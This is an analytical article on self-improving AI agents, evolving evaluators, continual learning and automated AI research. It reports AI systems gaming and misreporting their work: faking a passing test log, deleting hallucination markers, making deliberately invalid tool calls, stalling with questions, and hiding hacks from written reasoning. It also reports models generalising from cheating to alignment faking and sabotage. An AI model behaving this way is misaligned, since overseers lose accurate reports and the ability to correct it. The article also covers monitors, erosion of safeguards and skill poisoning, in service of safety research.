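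In the comparison with ELITE, the Darwin and Huxley Gödel Machines improved much more on the tasks that guided their search than on other benchmarks, probably because of overfitting. Their gain of more than 26 points was probably not due to chance alone, since choosing the best of 80 equally good variants would produce a gain of only about 15 points by chance. Some of the improvement was therefore probably real but specific to those tasks.

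Changing the tasks during the search may reduce the problem. In one experiment, Iacob and colleagues had agents write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. One group of searches used a fixed walking task, while the other gradually put larger obstacles in the robot's path. The final test was jumping, which neither group had practised. All five searches with obstacles led to a robot that could jump, compared with three of the five without them. The average score was 0.365 with obstacles and 0.306 without. Five searches per group are too few to be sure of the size of the effect, and clearing an obstacle is closer to jumping than walking is.

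### Faked logs and missing markers

Reward hacking means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. An early example is a EURISKO heuristic that added its own name to lists of discoverers. More recent examples come from the Darwin Gödel Machine, which changes its own code and keeps the versions that can still edit code.

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes an agent that was supposed to run a project's tests with a command-line tool. Without running the tests, the agent wrote a log that looked like the tool's output and showed every test passing. The log became part of the text the agent was working from, so in later steps the agent treated its changes as tested. The log may have been an ordinary hallucination, since it misled the agent as well as anyone reading it.

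The researchers then tried to have the system fix the fault. They added markers to the record of tool use and wrote a scoring function that used the markers to detect invented results. The system had to improve this score by changing its code. It found real solutions in many cases, but in others it removed the markers, although its instructions forbade this. With no markers to examine, the detector reported no invented results, and one such version received a perfect score. This is a clearer case of reward hacking because the edit disabled the measurement.

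A search can arrive at such an edit without any plan to deceive, by trying it once and keeping it because the score went up. Reinforcement learning can favour cheating in the same way, most strongly on tasks that are too hard for the model. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task it can't solve, and one attempt tricks the tests. Only that attempt earns a reward, so GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65, the same as it would give a rare honest success.

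Hubinger (2025) and others at Anthropic and Redwood Research found that learning to cheat on some tasks changed how a model behaved on others. They gave the model information about ways to cheat, through specially written documents or its prompt, and then trained it on real coding environments from Anthropic's own training. The model learned to cheat in those environments, and it also began to fake agreement with its developers' goals, cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage, including sabotage of the research project's own code. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in tests that resembled conversations, but not in tasks where it acted as an agent.

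It is less clear how readily models learn to cheat without such information. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many variations of reinforcement learning in which models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless their prompts told them to look for ways to do it. In one run, the measure of cheating rose about five times more slowly than the reward. These results are consistent, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen a trick that the model tries, and a model that already knows some tricks will try them sooner.

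*why do models task game* reports that DeepSeek v4 Pro's tendency to game a task depends on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's capability, and whether partial success earns points. A test in which the model expects close supervision could therefore understate how often it cheats in ordinary use.

### Google's penalty on written reasoning

An obvious response to cheating is to penalise a model when its written reasoning shows it planning to cheat. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally did something similar during training, when it applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well as to its solutions.

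*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report, states that open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61% over the run, measured by how often related terms appeared in the reasoning. But features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026) quotes the passage containing these figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

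If the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks that the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. Someone who judged the run by the model's vocabulary would have thought that most of the cheating had stopped.

In a similar run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Google estimated the effect from an existing small run that was not part of any production model, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. But the mechanism is general. Training reduces whatever the evaluator penalises, and leaving a plan out of the reasoning can be easier than abandoning the plan. Google cites the run as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

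### Evaluators that improve along with the agent

A fixed evaluator eventually becomes too easy, or the agent learns its weaknesses. The Red Queen Gödel Machine therefore improves the evaluator during the search. It is named after the biologist Leigh Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis, in which each species has to keep adapting because its competitors do.

The system builds on Huxley's search. One editable program contains the agents that do the work, the evaluators that grade it and the agent that edits the program. The search runs in stages called epochs:

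1. One evaluator stays fixed for the whole epoch and grades every working agent.
2. Meanwhile, the search also develops new evaluators. It scores them on a separate dataset with known answers, such as proofs that people have graded.
3. At the end of the epoch, a new evaluator replaces the old one only if it does better on that dataset.
4. The system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. It regrades old work with the new one when the search needs it.

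Erasing the scores matters because an agent that passes 70% of tests under a lenient grader may be worse than one that passes 50% under a strict grader. Mixing the two sets of scores would favour agents that happened to appear early.

Let $Q(e)$ be an evaluator's true score on the dataset. If each estimate of $Q$ is wrong by at most $\eta$, choosing the evaluator with the highest estimate guarantees that

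$$Q(e_{\text{new}}) \ge Q(e_{\text{old}}) - 2\eta$$

With estimates accurate to within 3 points, a replacement can be at most 6 points worse than the evaluator it replaces.

Iacob and colleagues evolved a code reviewer alongside the programmer. Ordinary tests still scored the programmer, and a set of accepted and rejected code changes scored the reviewer. With GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting, the programmer solved 82.1% of DeepSWE tasks that the search had not used, compared with 75.0% for the same kind of search without an evolving reviewer. The better reviewer may not explain the whole difference. Of the accepted edits, 83% changed code that the programmer and reviewer shared, so work on either one could have helped both.

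### Whether the error only moves

A natural objection to an evolving evaluator is that it only moves the error elsewhere. If a grader scores the agent and is itself scored against a dataset, any mistake in the dataset eventually reaches the agent. Even an accurate dataset may provide little information about the new kinds of work that the agent produces.

The experiments on mathematical proofs show how hard it can be to tell which system is better. A panel of three graders gave the evolved proof writer an average of 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a system designed by people. One grader came from the same search as the proof writer. Without that grader, the evolved writer scored 4.03 and the human-designed system 4.08. The human-designed system also earned full marks more often, on 55.0% of problems compared with 48.3%. These differences are well within the margin of error, so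 they don't establish that the evolved writer is better.

The same problem is more severe with scientific papers. The reviewer from the ordinary search accepted AI-written papers between 1.42 and 1.91 times as often as human ones. To correct this, Iacob and colleagues collected AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted, and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI and human papers at similar rates, but it had become very strict. On a set of human papers, half of which conferences had accepted, it accepted 32% and agreed with the conferences on 80% of the set. These figures imply that it rejected about 38% of the papers the conferences had accepted and accepted only about 2% of those they had rejected.

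So some of the error shifted from leniency towards AI papers to severity towards good human ones. Equal acceptance rates are also fair only if the two groups of papers are equally good, and no human reviewer read the AI papers. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the evolved writer's papers and 21.8% of those from the ordinary search. The strictest reviewer accepted 5% and the most lenient 86%, so the panel's average depends heavily on which reviewers are in it.

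The method still has value despite this objection. Grading a proof is often easier than writing one, and the labels come from people and lie outside the code that the agents can change. Any remaining error is better in those labels than in a grader that the system can edit. Chen and colleagues consider it an open question whether evaluators converge or become more biased as they are repeatedly improved.

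### Safeguards that the system can edit

The markers in the Darwin experiment were inside code that the agent could change. An edit can likewise weaken any safeguard in an editable scaffold $\Sigma$, such as an instruction to ask before deleting files, a filter for private data or a remembered rule about whom to trust.

Selection can favour weaker safeguards. A confirmation step takes time, and a refusal counts as a failure if the benchmark only rewards finished tasks. If asking for permission makes an agent run out of time on 2% of tasks that it would otherwise complete, a version without that step scores 2 points higher, and the score doesn't count the accidents the step would have prevented. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that safety training can reduce a model's reasoning performance, so a search for higher performance could discard that training.

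A safeguard can also disappear without any such pressure, because no test detects the loss. If each edit has a 1% chance of damaging an untested safeguard, the probability that the safeguard survives 80 edits is $0.99^{80}$, or about 45%.

### Safety drift without an attacker

Much research on agent security concerns attackers who plant instructions in an agent's memory or tools. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, looked for harm that arises from self-improvement alone. One of their agents, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked on SWE-bench for three rounds and wrote down general strategies from its experience. They then asked it to write harmful code. Adding the strategies to its prompt, with no change to its weights, lowered its refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 0.6% to 20.6%. Part of the drop in refusals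 may come from having long coding advice in the prompt, whatever it says.

Changing the weights had similar effects. Models that trained themselves with Absolute Zero gave fewer safe answers than their starting models on every safety test Shao and colleagues tried, and their safety declined gradually over 200 training steps. A different agent stopped avoiding phishing websites after it practised using a computer.

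An agent can also learn a bad lesson from good feedback stored in its memory. In one example, a customer-service agent had records showing that refunds led to high ratings, and it began offering refunds to customers who hadn't asked for them. Researchers wrote memories for 40 cases of this kind and tested leading models on them. More than 60% of the time, the models chose an action that had worked before but harmed the user or the business.

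*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared each self-changing agent with an unchanged copy. The agents worked as personal assistants for a fictional user, with access to email, calendars, and financial and health records. The self-changing agent first did five ordinary tasks, during which it could revise its instructions, memory or tools. The researchers then switched off self-modification and gave both agents five more tasks that they could complete safely.

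The self-changing agents completed 47.2% of these later tasks, compared with 35.7% for the unchanged agents. They also behaved unsafely in 43.9% of the tasks, while the unchanged agents never did. The unchanged agents' rate is zero because the researchers searched for tasks in which the changed agent behaved unsafely and its unchanged copy did not.

A fairer comparison includes every task that the search tried. The self-changing agents behaved unsafely in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), compared with 833 of 3,435 (24%) for the unchanged agents. On 514 tasks only the self-changing agent behaved unsafely, and on 242 only the unchanged one did. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but the search was designed to make the self-changing agents fail, so the gap in ordinary use could be smaller.

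Agents' changes to their own tools, instructions and memories sometimes led to unsafe behaviour. One agent wrote a tool that removed private details only if the caller requested it, whereas the original procedure removed them by default. Other agents added rules with words such as "always", which then took priority over a safety instruction. Agents that shortened their memories sometimes kept a fact but lost the note about when it applied. Changes to tools led to unsafe behaviour in 56% of the selected tests, compared with 39% for instructions and 37% for memory.

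Drift therefore happens without an attacker, but *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), another survey, concludes that existing studies can't establish how often. It recommends giving a system only harmless changes to choose from, repeating a fixed set of safety tests, and recording which changes the system keeps and which it rejects. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* cites work in which small losses accumulated until safe behaviour suddenly collapsed, so the pace of drift matters too.

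### Isolation, outside checks and rollback

Isolation keeps the evaluator and the most important safeguards where the system can't change them. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, agents can rewrite almost everything except the code that runs the search and records the scores. Sakana AI ran the Darwin Gödel Machine in closed computing environments called sandboxes, with human supervision and strict limits on web access. An agent isolated this way can't edit its test results, but it can still produce work that a grader overrates.

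*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* describes a formal result that a system can't keep changing itself in complete isolation and remain as safe as it was. Because the result depends on the assumptions of the proof, the survey treats it as a constraint on design. The conclusion resembles Schaul's argument that a closed system can't correct its own feedback. An agent that keeps changing needs a continuing supply of information about what people consider safe.

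An outside check can supply some of that information by testing each new version before it replaces the old one. A test of 100 harmful requests would be enough to detect a fall in refusals from 99.4% to 54.4%, but it would probably miss a fall to 98.4%, which is about one more failure per hundred. Each new version should be compared with the original, because a rule that allows each version to be 1 point less safe than its parent would allow a loss of 20 points after 20 updates. Disagreement between two evaluators can also be a warning. In one autonomous training run, the system began to treat candidates as suspect when their internal scores rose while an external score stayed flat.

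Monitoring can catch some problems after an update. Das and colleagues built a monitor that read Kimi K2.5's written reasoning and looked for risks the model had noticed but not resolved. It stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures from changed instructions or memory, but only 55% of those from changed tools, because the reasoning can look harmless when the fault is inside the tool. The monitor also depends on the model writing down its plans, which the penalty in Google's training run discouraged.

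Keeping every version of an agent makes it possible to trace a problem and return to an earlier version. Sakana AI's researchers found the missing markers quickly because the system had recorded every change. Reverting automatically is harder because it requires a way to recognise the bad change. Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm undoes changes that lower the rate of reward, so it would keep an edit that removed a safeguard and raised the reward.

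Undoing a change in memory is more complicated than restoring an old file, because deleting a false memory leaves in place any conclusions the agent has already drawn from it. The Red Queen Gödel Machine solves a similar problem by recording which scores depended on which evaluator, and an agent could likewise record which conclusions depended on which memories. But rollback restores only the agent, so it can't recover a refund the agent has paid or a health record it has sent to an employer.

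## Adaptive systems in everyday use

Recommendation systems have adjusted themselves to their users for decades, but most language models stop learning before anyone outside the company uses them. Niu and colleagues describe the usual practice as training a model, freezing it and then running it unchanged. A product built on a frozen model can still change through use, and its changes differ mainly in what remains after the session ends:

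| What persists | Examples | Undoing a bad change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A chatbot without memory, weights adapted for a single task | Start a new session |
| A memory or skill file | Coding agents that save notes and procedures | Edit or delete the file |
| Updated weights or statistics | Recommendation systems, Cursor's code completion | Restore an earlier version |

Zhou and colleagues find that commercial coding agents favour files and editable scaffolds, which people can inspect.

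### Bandits in recommendation and advertising

A news site has to choose a headline without knowing which one readers will click, so it faces the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. It is simpler than full reinforcement learning because showing one headline doesn't change the situation the site faces at its next choice.

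One widely used solution is Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agent to modify in much the same way. A headline with $c$ clicks in $n$ showings gets a random draw from

$$\text{Beta}(1 + c,\ 1 + n - c)$$

and the site shows the headline with the highest draw.

Suppose a site chooses between two headlines by drawing a plausible click rate for each, based on its record, and showing the one with the higher draw. Headline A has 30 clicks in 1,000 showings, a record held fixed here for simplicity, and headline B is new. B's draw could be anywhere between 0 and 1, so B has about a 97% chance of being shown. That chance falls to about 40% after B gets 2 clicks in 100 showings, and to about 8% if it reaches 1,000 showings with 20 clicks. The system moves towards the better headline without ever ruling out the other. In practice, designers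 start a new headline from a typical click rate so that it isn't shown too often at first.

Contextual bandits also use information about the reader, such as location and past clicks. In 2010 Lihong Li and colleagues tested one on records from Yahoo's front page, where it got 12.5% more clicks than a bandit that treated all readers alike. An advertising system typically multiplies the estimated click rate by the advertiser's bid. An ad with a 2% click rate and a bid of $1 is worth 2 cents per showing, so it outranks one with a 3% rate and a bid of 50 cents.

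These systems can update their estimates within minutes, but they can't replace the formula. Like a chess program with a fixed learning algorithm, a bandit gets better at its task without getting better at learning. It also can't write a better headline or detect that clicks are a poor measure of what readers value, so a misleading headline that attracts clicks wins unless people change the reward to include something like reading time.

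### Cursor's code completion

The code editor Cursor retrains its Tab model, a neural network, on its users' choices. The model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. It handles more than 400 million requests a day.

To explain the reward, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, use a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

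$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

The expected reward is 0.15 for a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance and −0.15 for one with a 10% chance. The model therefore learns to make no suggestion when the chance is below 25%. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on possible edits elsewhere in the code.

Cursor updates its model's weights with a policy-gradient method, which needs actions taken by the current version. Cursor therefore has to release each new version to users before it can collect data for training the next one. Releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

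The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. Since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$, users accepted about as many suggestions as before. The model improved mostly by leaving out suggestions they would have rejected.

### How Cursor's coding agent avoided bad scores

In March 2026 Cursor described a similar process for Composer, its model for longer programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say that Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. Each cycle turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards and updates all the model's weights. Cursor then runs the new version on a set of benchmarks and releases it only if it isn't significantly worse.

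In a comparison of versions on live users, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, while dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and delays by 10.3%. The first two gains are small, but the process can repeat several times a day.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. One relied on Cursor's practice of discarding training examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool. On tasks where it was likely to fail, Composer learned to make an invalid request so that the failure wouldn't count. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid requests as failures.

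The second trick was harder to recognise because asking a question is often the right thing to do. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so it learned to put off risky ones by asking the user for clarification. Cursor's monitoring showed the rate of editing beginning to fall steeply, and Cursor changed the reward. In both cases, Composer had found an action that carried no penalty. Tab also receives no penalty for showing nothing, but its designers intended that behaviour.

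Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make it harder for a model to cheat, because people who are trying to get work done notice when it doesn't help. This is true only of failures that users notice and that affect the reward. Neither trick would have increased the model's reward if the reward had fully measured what users wanted.

Users' reactions can also be misleading. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of small models that learn on the job, uses one simulated user who knows the outcome of each purchase and another who sees the conversation but not the company's database. The second user might thank an agent for a refund that the agent never entered. Cursor expects clearer feedback as tasks get longer, since users will judge finished work instead of a single edit, but each judgement will take longer to arrive.

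Other companies use live feedback less directly. Cognition says it uses problems in production to guide how it trains models for its Windsurf editor. When its staff found that an agent lacked efficient tools for tracing definitions through code, they added them to both the product and the training environment, then trained the model again.

### Test-time training

A model can also change its weights for the one problem in front of it, which researchers call test-time training. An early version from 2020 classified photographs. Before naming the object in a photo $x$, the network rotated the photo and practised predicting the rotation, a task for which the program already knew the answer. It then took one or more steps of the form

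$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta L_{\text{self}}(\theta;\, x)$$

where $L_{\text{self}}$ is the error on the practice task, and used the new weights $\theta'$ to name the object. This can help with a foggy photo, for instance, if the network originally trained on clear ones.

Language models can do something similar by creating practice material from a question. SEAL's fine-tuning on notes about a passage is closely related. After answering, the system can discard $\theta'$ or keep it for the next question. Chen and colleagues also describe systems that save lessons from their reasoning in small memories, and others with a "sleep" phase that moves recent experience into the long-term weights.

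The practice task has to be related to the real one. Some methods adjust the model to be more confident in its predictions. This can entrench a mistake, as can rewarding the model for agreeing with itself, and keeping the updated weights spreads the mistake to later questions.

### From Voyager to skill files

Saving a procedure as text or code avoids changing the model's weights. Voyager, a 2023 agent that played *Minecraft* using the language model GPT-4, used this approach. GPT-4 proposed a task suited to the agent's situation, such as making a stone pickaxe, and wrote a program to do it. It then revised the program using error messages and the results of running it in the game. Once GPT-4, in a separate call, judged the task complete, Voyager stored the program with a description. It could later retrieve the program by its description and use it inside a larger one.

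Current agents use a more general format called a skill, which is a folder with a main instruction file and sometimes scripts or reference documents. The agent first sees only each skill's name and description, and reads the rest if the skill seems relevant. Anthropic published the format as an open standard in December 2025, according to *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026). *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later counted about two million public and commercial skills, including some duplicates.

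Li and colleagues also tested seven combinations of model and scaffold on 84 tasks in fields from software to healthcare. Skills written by people raised the average pass rate from 24.3% to 40.6%, while skills written by models brought no measurable gain. The human-written skills added 51.9 points in healthcare but only 4.5 in software engineering, where models already know the usual procedures.

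Five of the combinations also wrote their own skills before starting, which lowered their average by 1.3 points. Models often wrote advice too vague to help, such as recommending a particular data-processing package without explaining how to use it. In specialised fields, they sometimes failed to recognise that they needed expert knowledge.

In a later version with 87 tasks and 18 combinations, human-written skills raised scores by 16.6 points. Models using skills they had written themselves scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than they did with no skills. Li and colleagues caution that this deficit partly reflects how agents find and use the skills, as well as what the skills contain. Human-written skills also lowered scores on 13 tasks, often because they prescribed a complicated procedure where a simple one would do. Short skills raised scores by 19.0 points, and comprehensive ones by only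 0.7.

### What happens when models rewrite skills

An agent could also start from an expert's skill, but rewriting it without testing it can make it worse. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked six models to find problems in expert skills and rewrite them 30 times, without trying them on any task. Each model then used its own rewritten skills. On SkillsBench, the average pass rate fell by 7.1 points after one rewrite and by 14.6 after 30. On a set of logic questions, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.4%, the same as with no skill.

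To find out what the rewriting removed, Guo and colleagues had each model write ten skills on the same topic without seeing the expert's version. They then split the expert's skill into single items, such as a command or a warning. After thirty rounds, 84.2% of the items that appeared in all ten of the model's own versions had survived, compared with 23.1% of those that appeared in none. The models had mostly kept what they would have written anyway and removed what only the expert knew. Model collapse is similar in that the rarest material disappears first.

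Restoring the expert's lost items reversed most of the performance decline on SkillsBench, about twice as much as restoring the other lost items did. This is good evidence that removing the expert's items caused much of the decline. Marking such items in the original skill and adding an instruction for the agent to follow them raised the pass rate by 4.8 points.

Rewriting works better when the system tests the result. Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, built a system in which an agent runs a skill, reads the records of failed attempts, writes a new version and tests it. A "meta-skill" contains the instructions for this process, and the agent can use the process to improve the meta-skill too. With the model GPT-6 Luna, the pass rates on 83 SkillsBench tasks were:

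| Skills | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Written by the model before the task | 42.9% |
| Skill∞ with its original meta-skill | 55.9% |
| Written by people | 56.4% |
| Skill∞ with its improved meta-skill | 60.7% |

Models can therefore write skills at least as useful as human-written ones when they have test results to learn from. The last row is also some evidence of recursion, because a better procedure produced better skills. But the improved meta-skill beat the original by only about four tasks, and improving it took extra computation.

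Live services have begun to use verified experience in the same way. Chalef and colleagues at the company Zep AI describe a service that turns successful runs into skills. Strong evidence of success has to come from a registered tool, an authorised person or an outside system, not from the agent itself. Skills from a strong model's runs raised the pass rates of three weaker models by 4.5 to 18.8 points. The weaker models repeated the same tasks, and most of the gain was on tasks the strong model had solved. The skills therefore suit a business with recurring work, but the test doesn't show that they help with new tasks. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) also finds that libraries which check new skills usually do better than those that accept anything an agent proposes.

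### A robot that never found the top shelf

*What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that tried to build up skills for a household robot. In a simulated kitchen, the robot had to find mustard and mayonnaise and put them on the top shelf of a fridge, which took about 15 steps. In each round, the agent ran the robot, looked for the cause of its failures, and wrote new code or installed another AI model. It tested each change before using it. People could repair the testing software but couldn't write the robot's code. The experiment ran for 123 rounds over several weeks.

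The agent learned to search for objects outside the robot's view. The mustard and mayonnaise started out of sight, and at first the robot reached for objects that looked similar. After Wang corrected the evaluator to report that the target wasn't visible, the agent asked for a model that could choose where to look. It found a bug in the model it received, requested a repair and turned the repaired model into a working skill by round 16.

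The fridge task never succeeded. The robot's vision models could find shelves but couldn't identify the top one. The agent could edit code but couldn't give those models a new ability, so it kept adding geometric rules. One skill grew to about 3,000 lines with 33 adjustable thresholds and still worked only from certain viewpoints. A small model that could interpret both images and language found the right shelf in all four recorded views Wang tried. The agent installed models of this kind only after a person suggested it, and the robot's code never called them.

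The length of the task made learning harder. If $\pi_j$ is the chance of reaching step $j$ and $p_i$ is the chance of success at step $i$, an improvement $\Delta p_j$ raises the success rate of the whole task by

$$\Delta S = \pi_j \,\Delta p_j \prod_{i>j} p_i$$

Suppose the robot reaches the grasping step in 5% of runs and finishes the task 10% of the time after a successful grasp. Raising the grasp's success rate from 40% to 80% adds only $0.05 \times 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.002$, or 0.2 percentage points, to the overall success rate. The improvement would also be hard to detect because so few test runs would include a grasp attempt. Nearly all the accepted changes were to perception, the first step.

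Errors in the evaluator misdirected the agent too. One test treated everything within a sphere around the arm's base as reachable, so the robot learned to park at the sphere's edge, where its grasps failed. The system also recorded some untried ideas as failures, which made the agent less likely to try them. People made 113 repairs to the testing software, about twice the number of changes to the robot's code that passed the tests.

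Wang concludes that the agent rarely held the robot back, but this comes from a single experiment without controls. The model also matters. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) found that weaker models mostly recombined skills from a library, while stronger ones wrote new approaches instead.

In software, a failed test often identifies the fault, the agent can edit the faulty code, and the test can be repeated exactly with little effort. Each of these advantages was missing at some point in Wang's experiment, even though the kitchen was simulated. Real robots add other difficulties. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* notes that sensors can register the result incorrectly, grippers wear out and calibration drifts, so an old and a new version may not be tested under the same conditions. Good test equipment can reduce these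 problems. Wang cites ENPIRE, in which coding agents achieved near-perfect success on delicate tasks with real robots, using a system that automatically reset the scene and checked the outcome.

### Why most language models keep fixed weights

AI companies disagree more about how hard and how necessary continual learning is, in which a model keeps learning after release, than about whether it would be useful. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying in August 2025 that the problem might be "not as difficult as it seems". The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In February 2026 Amodei doubted that it was necessary, and suggested that doing without it might be one way to make AI safe. The startup Noeri has raised $110 million to build models that learn on the job, according to Jack Clark's newsletter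 Import AI. But in November 2026 Chalef and colleagues wrote that each run of an agent still starts from the same weights.

One reason is forgetting. A network uses the same weights for many abilities, so an update that lowers its error on new data can raise its error on anything the new data leaves out. *CLaaS* (2026), a paper on learning from live use, cites evidence that this "catastrophic forgetting" gets worse as language models get larger. Mixing examples of earlier tasks into the new data reduces forgetting, as does training a small set of added weights while keeping the original ones fixed.

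Cost is another obstacle. *TFGN* (2026) describes full retraining as prohibitively expensive for the largest models, even to add a language or a new set of regulations. Giving each user a personal model would also take a lot of storage. At one byte per weight, a trillion-weight model takes up a terabyte, so copies for a million users would need a million terabytes. Storing only a small set of added weights for each user would take less space, and a text file of memories takes almost none.

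Users can also manipulate a system that learns from them. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of release, after users got it to post racist messages. If all users share the same weights, manipulation by a few can affect everyone else.

Memory and skill files don't remove this danger. Chalef and colleagues cite an attack in which someone who could only send an agent messages got it to write malicious records into its own memory. They also cite a study that found 157 malicious skills among 98,380 public ones. An agent can also acquire a bad skill from an ordinary user. *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (2026) describes learned skills that have a personal agent carry out instructions it finds in outside content without asking the user first. But a company can at least read these files and limit each one to a single user.

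Finally, a model that keeps changing is hard to test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* notes that government testers currently examine a fixed model, so their results hold only until the next update. Many alignment methods also assume an unchanging model, according to *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025). Cursor reruns its benchmarks before each release, which works for automatic tests that fit into a five-hour cycle. If Cursor released versions at that pace without a break, a two-week safety evaluation would be 67 versions out of date when it finished.

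## AI systems that do AI research

A model whose weights stay fixed after release can still help to build the model that replaces it. The "self" that improves is then the whole laboratory. If $M_n$ is the lab's current model, $H$ its staff and $C$ its computing power, one generation of work is

$$M_{n+1} = \text{Lab}(M_n, H, C)$$

The lab's improvement is recursive to the extent that a better model $M_n$ leads to a better successor $M_{n+1}$, or to the same successor sooner, as when AlphaEvolve shortened Gemini's training. In a controlled test, the same staff would build the next model twice, once with help from the current model and once from an older one. A second large training run would be so expensive that researchers rely on indirect evidence.

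### The steps of a research project

Suppose a team suspects that its model misses early details in long documents. The team has to decide whether the problem is worth several weeks of work, then design an experiment, such as training two small models on different mixes of long and short texts. It writes the code, launches the training runs and restarts them when a machine fails. Then the team has to judge whether a 2-point difference between the models is real, whether it would also appear in a much larger model, and whether to drop the idea.

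Writing and running code give the fastest feedback, because mistakes soon show up as a crash or a training error that stops falling. A badly chosen research question may look fine for months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sorts the text coding agents produced for the company's researchers into similar steps, using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI. In January 2026 the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. The amount of text is a crude measure, since a decision can take one sentence and the program that carries it out can take thousands of lines.

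### Autoresearch and A-Evolve-Training

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released autoresearch, which automates most of these steps for a small language model on a single graphics processor. An agent edits the training code, trains the model for five minutes and measures its error on text held back from training. The agent keeps the edit if the error has fallen and otherwise restores the old code, then tries another edit. The loop can run roughly 100 experiments overnight. Karpathy reported that two days of this produced about 20 useful changes, which together cut the time needed to train a larger model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

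Autoresearch is program search applied to training code. The five-minute limit on each experiment makes results easy to compare, but it also leads the agent to discard any change that slows learning at first but would improve results after an hour. Karpathy had already decided what to measure, so the agent doesn't choose its own research question.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several other projects with a fixed score. In one, the company Prime Intellect had agents search for faster ways to train a small model and reported that the agents beat its human baseline.

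Shi, He and colleagues (2026), in *A-Evolve-Training*, ran a loop of this kind on a much larger scale at Amazon. Their closed loop post-trained a 30-billion-weight model that was entered in the NVIDIA Nemotron-Reasoning Challenge, a public competition in which models have to work out the hidden rules behind logic puzzles. Researchers can repeat a small model's training run several times to average out the noise, but at 30 billion weights each repeat is expensive and takes hours or days to produce results.

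Each round went as follows:

1. Eight identical agents started from the same model, data pipeline and code, which a person had checked. One agent left the recipe unchanged, to show how much scores varied by chance. The other seven each explored a different kind of change, such as the mix of data or the training schedule.
2. The agents edited their recipes, launched the training runs, fixed failures and recorded the scores.
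3. Another agent summarised the results and compared the system's internal scores with the competition's public leaderboard.
4. A "meta agent" rewrote the search policy for the next round, including a list of dead ends. It couldn't change the starting code or its own basic rules.

Only the policy and a log of findings carried over between rounds. Shi and colleagues had first tried specialised agents for data, training and evaluation, which passed work to each other like members of a human team. That version failed, and one reason they give is that small unnoticed differences built up as the agents handed over unfinished work, making it unclear which change had caused a result.

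After four rounds, the model ranked 8th of about 4,000 with a score of 0.86, compared with 0.87 for the best human entry. The system has also completed post-training runs on models with 120 billion and 550 billion weights, but there were no human entries of that size to compare them with.

In the later rounds, the internal score became misleading. Some candidates raised it to between 0.93 and 0.94, and raised the score on equation puzzles, a visible weak spot, from about 0.65 to as high as 0.82, but their leaderboard scores stayed between 0.84 and 0.85. In response, the meta agent asked for changes that might lower the internal score but raise the leaderboard score, such as reducing the share of puzzle types that were too common in the training data.

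Shi and colleagues call this a discovery. It was a sensible scientific step, but people had already given the meta agent fixed rules to favor the leaderboard over the internal score and to treat a gap between them as a signal. The system still had to work out what the gap meant and what to try next.

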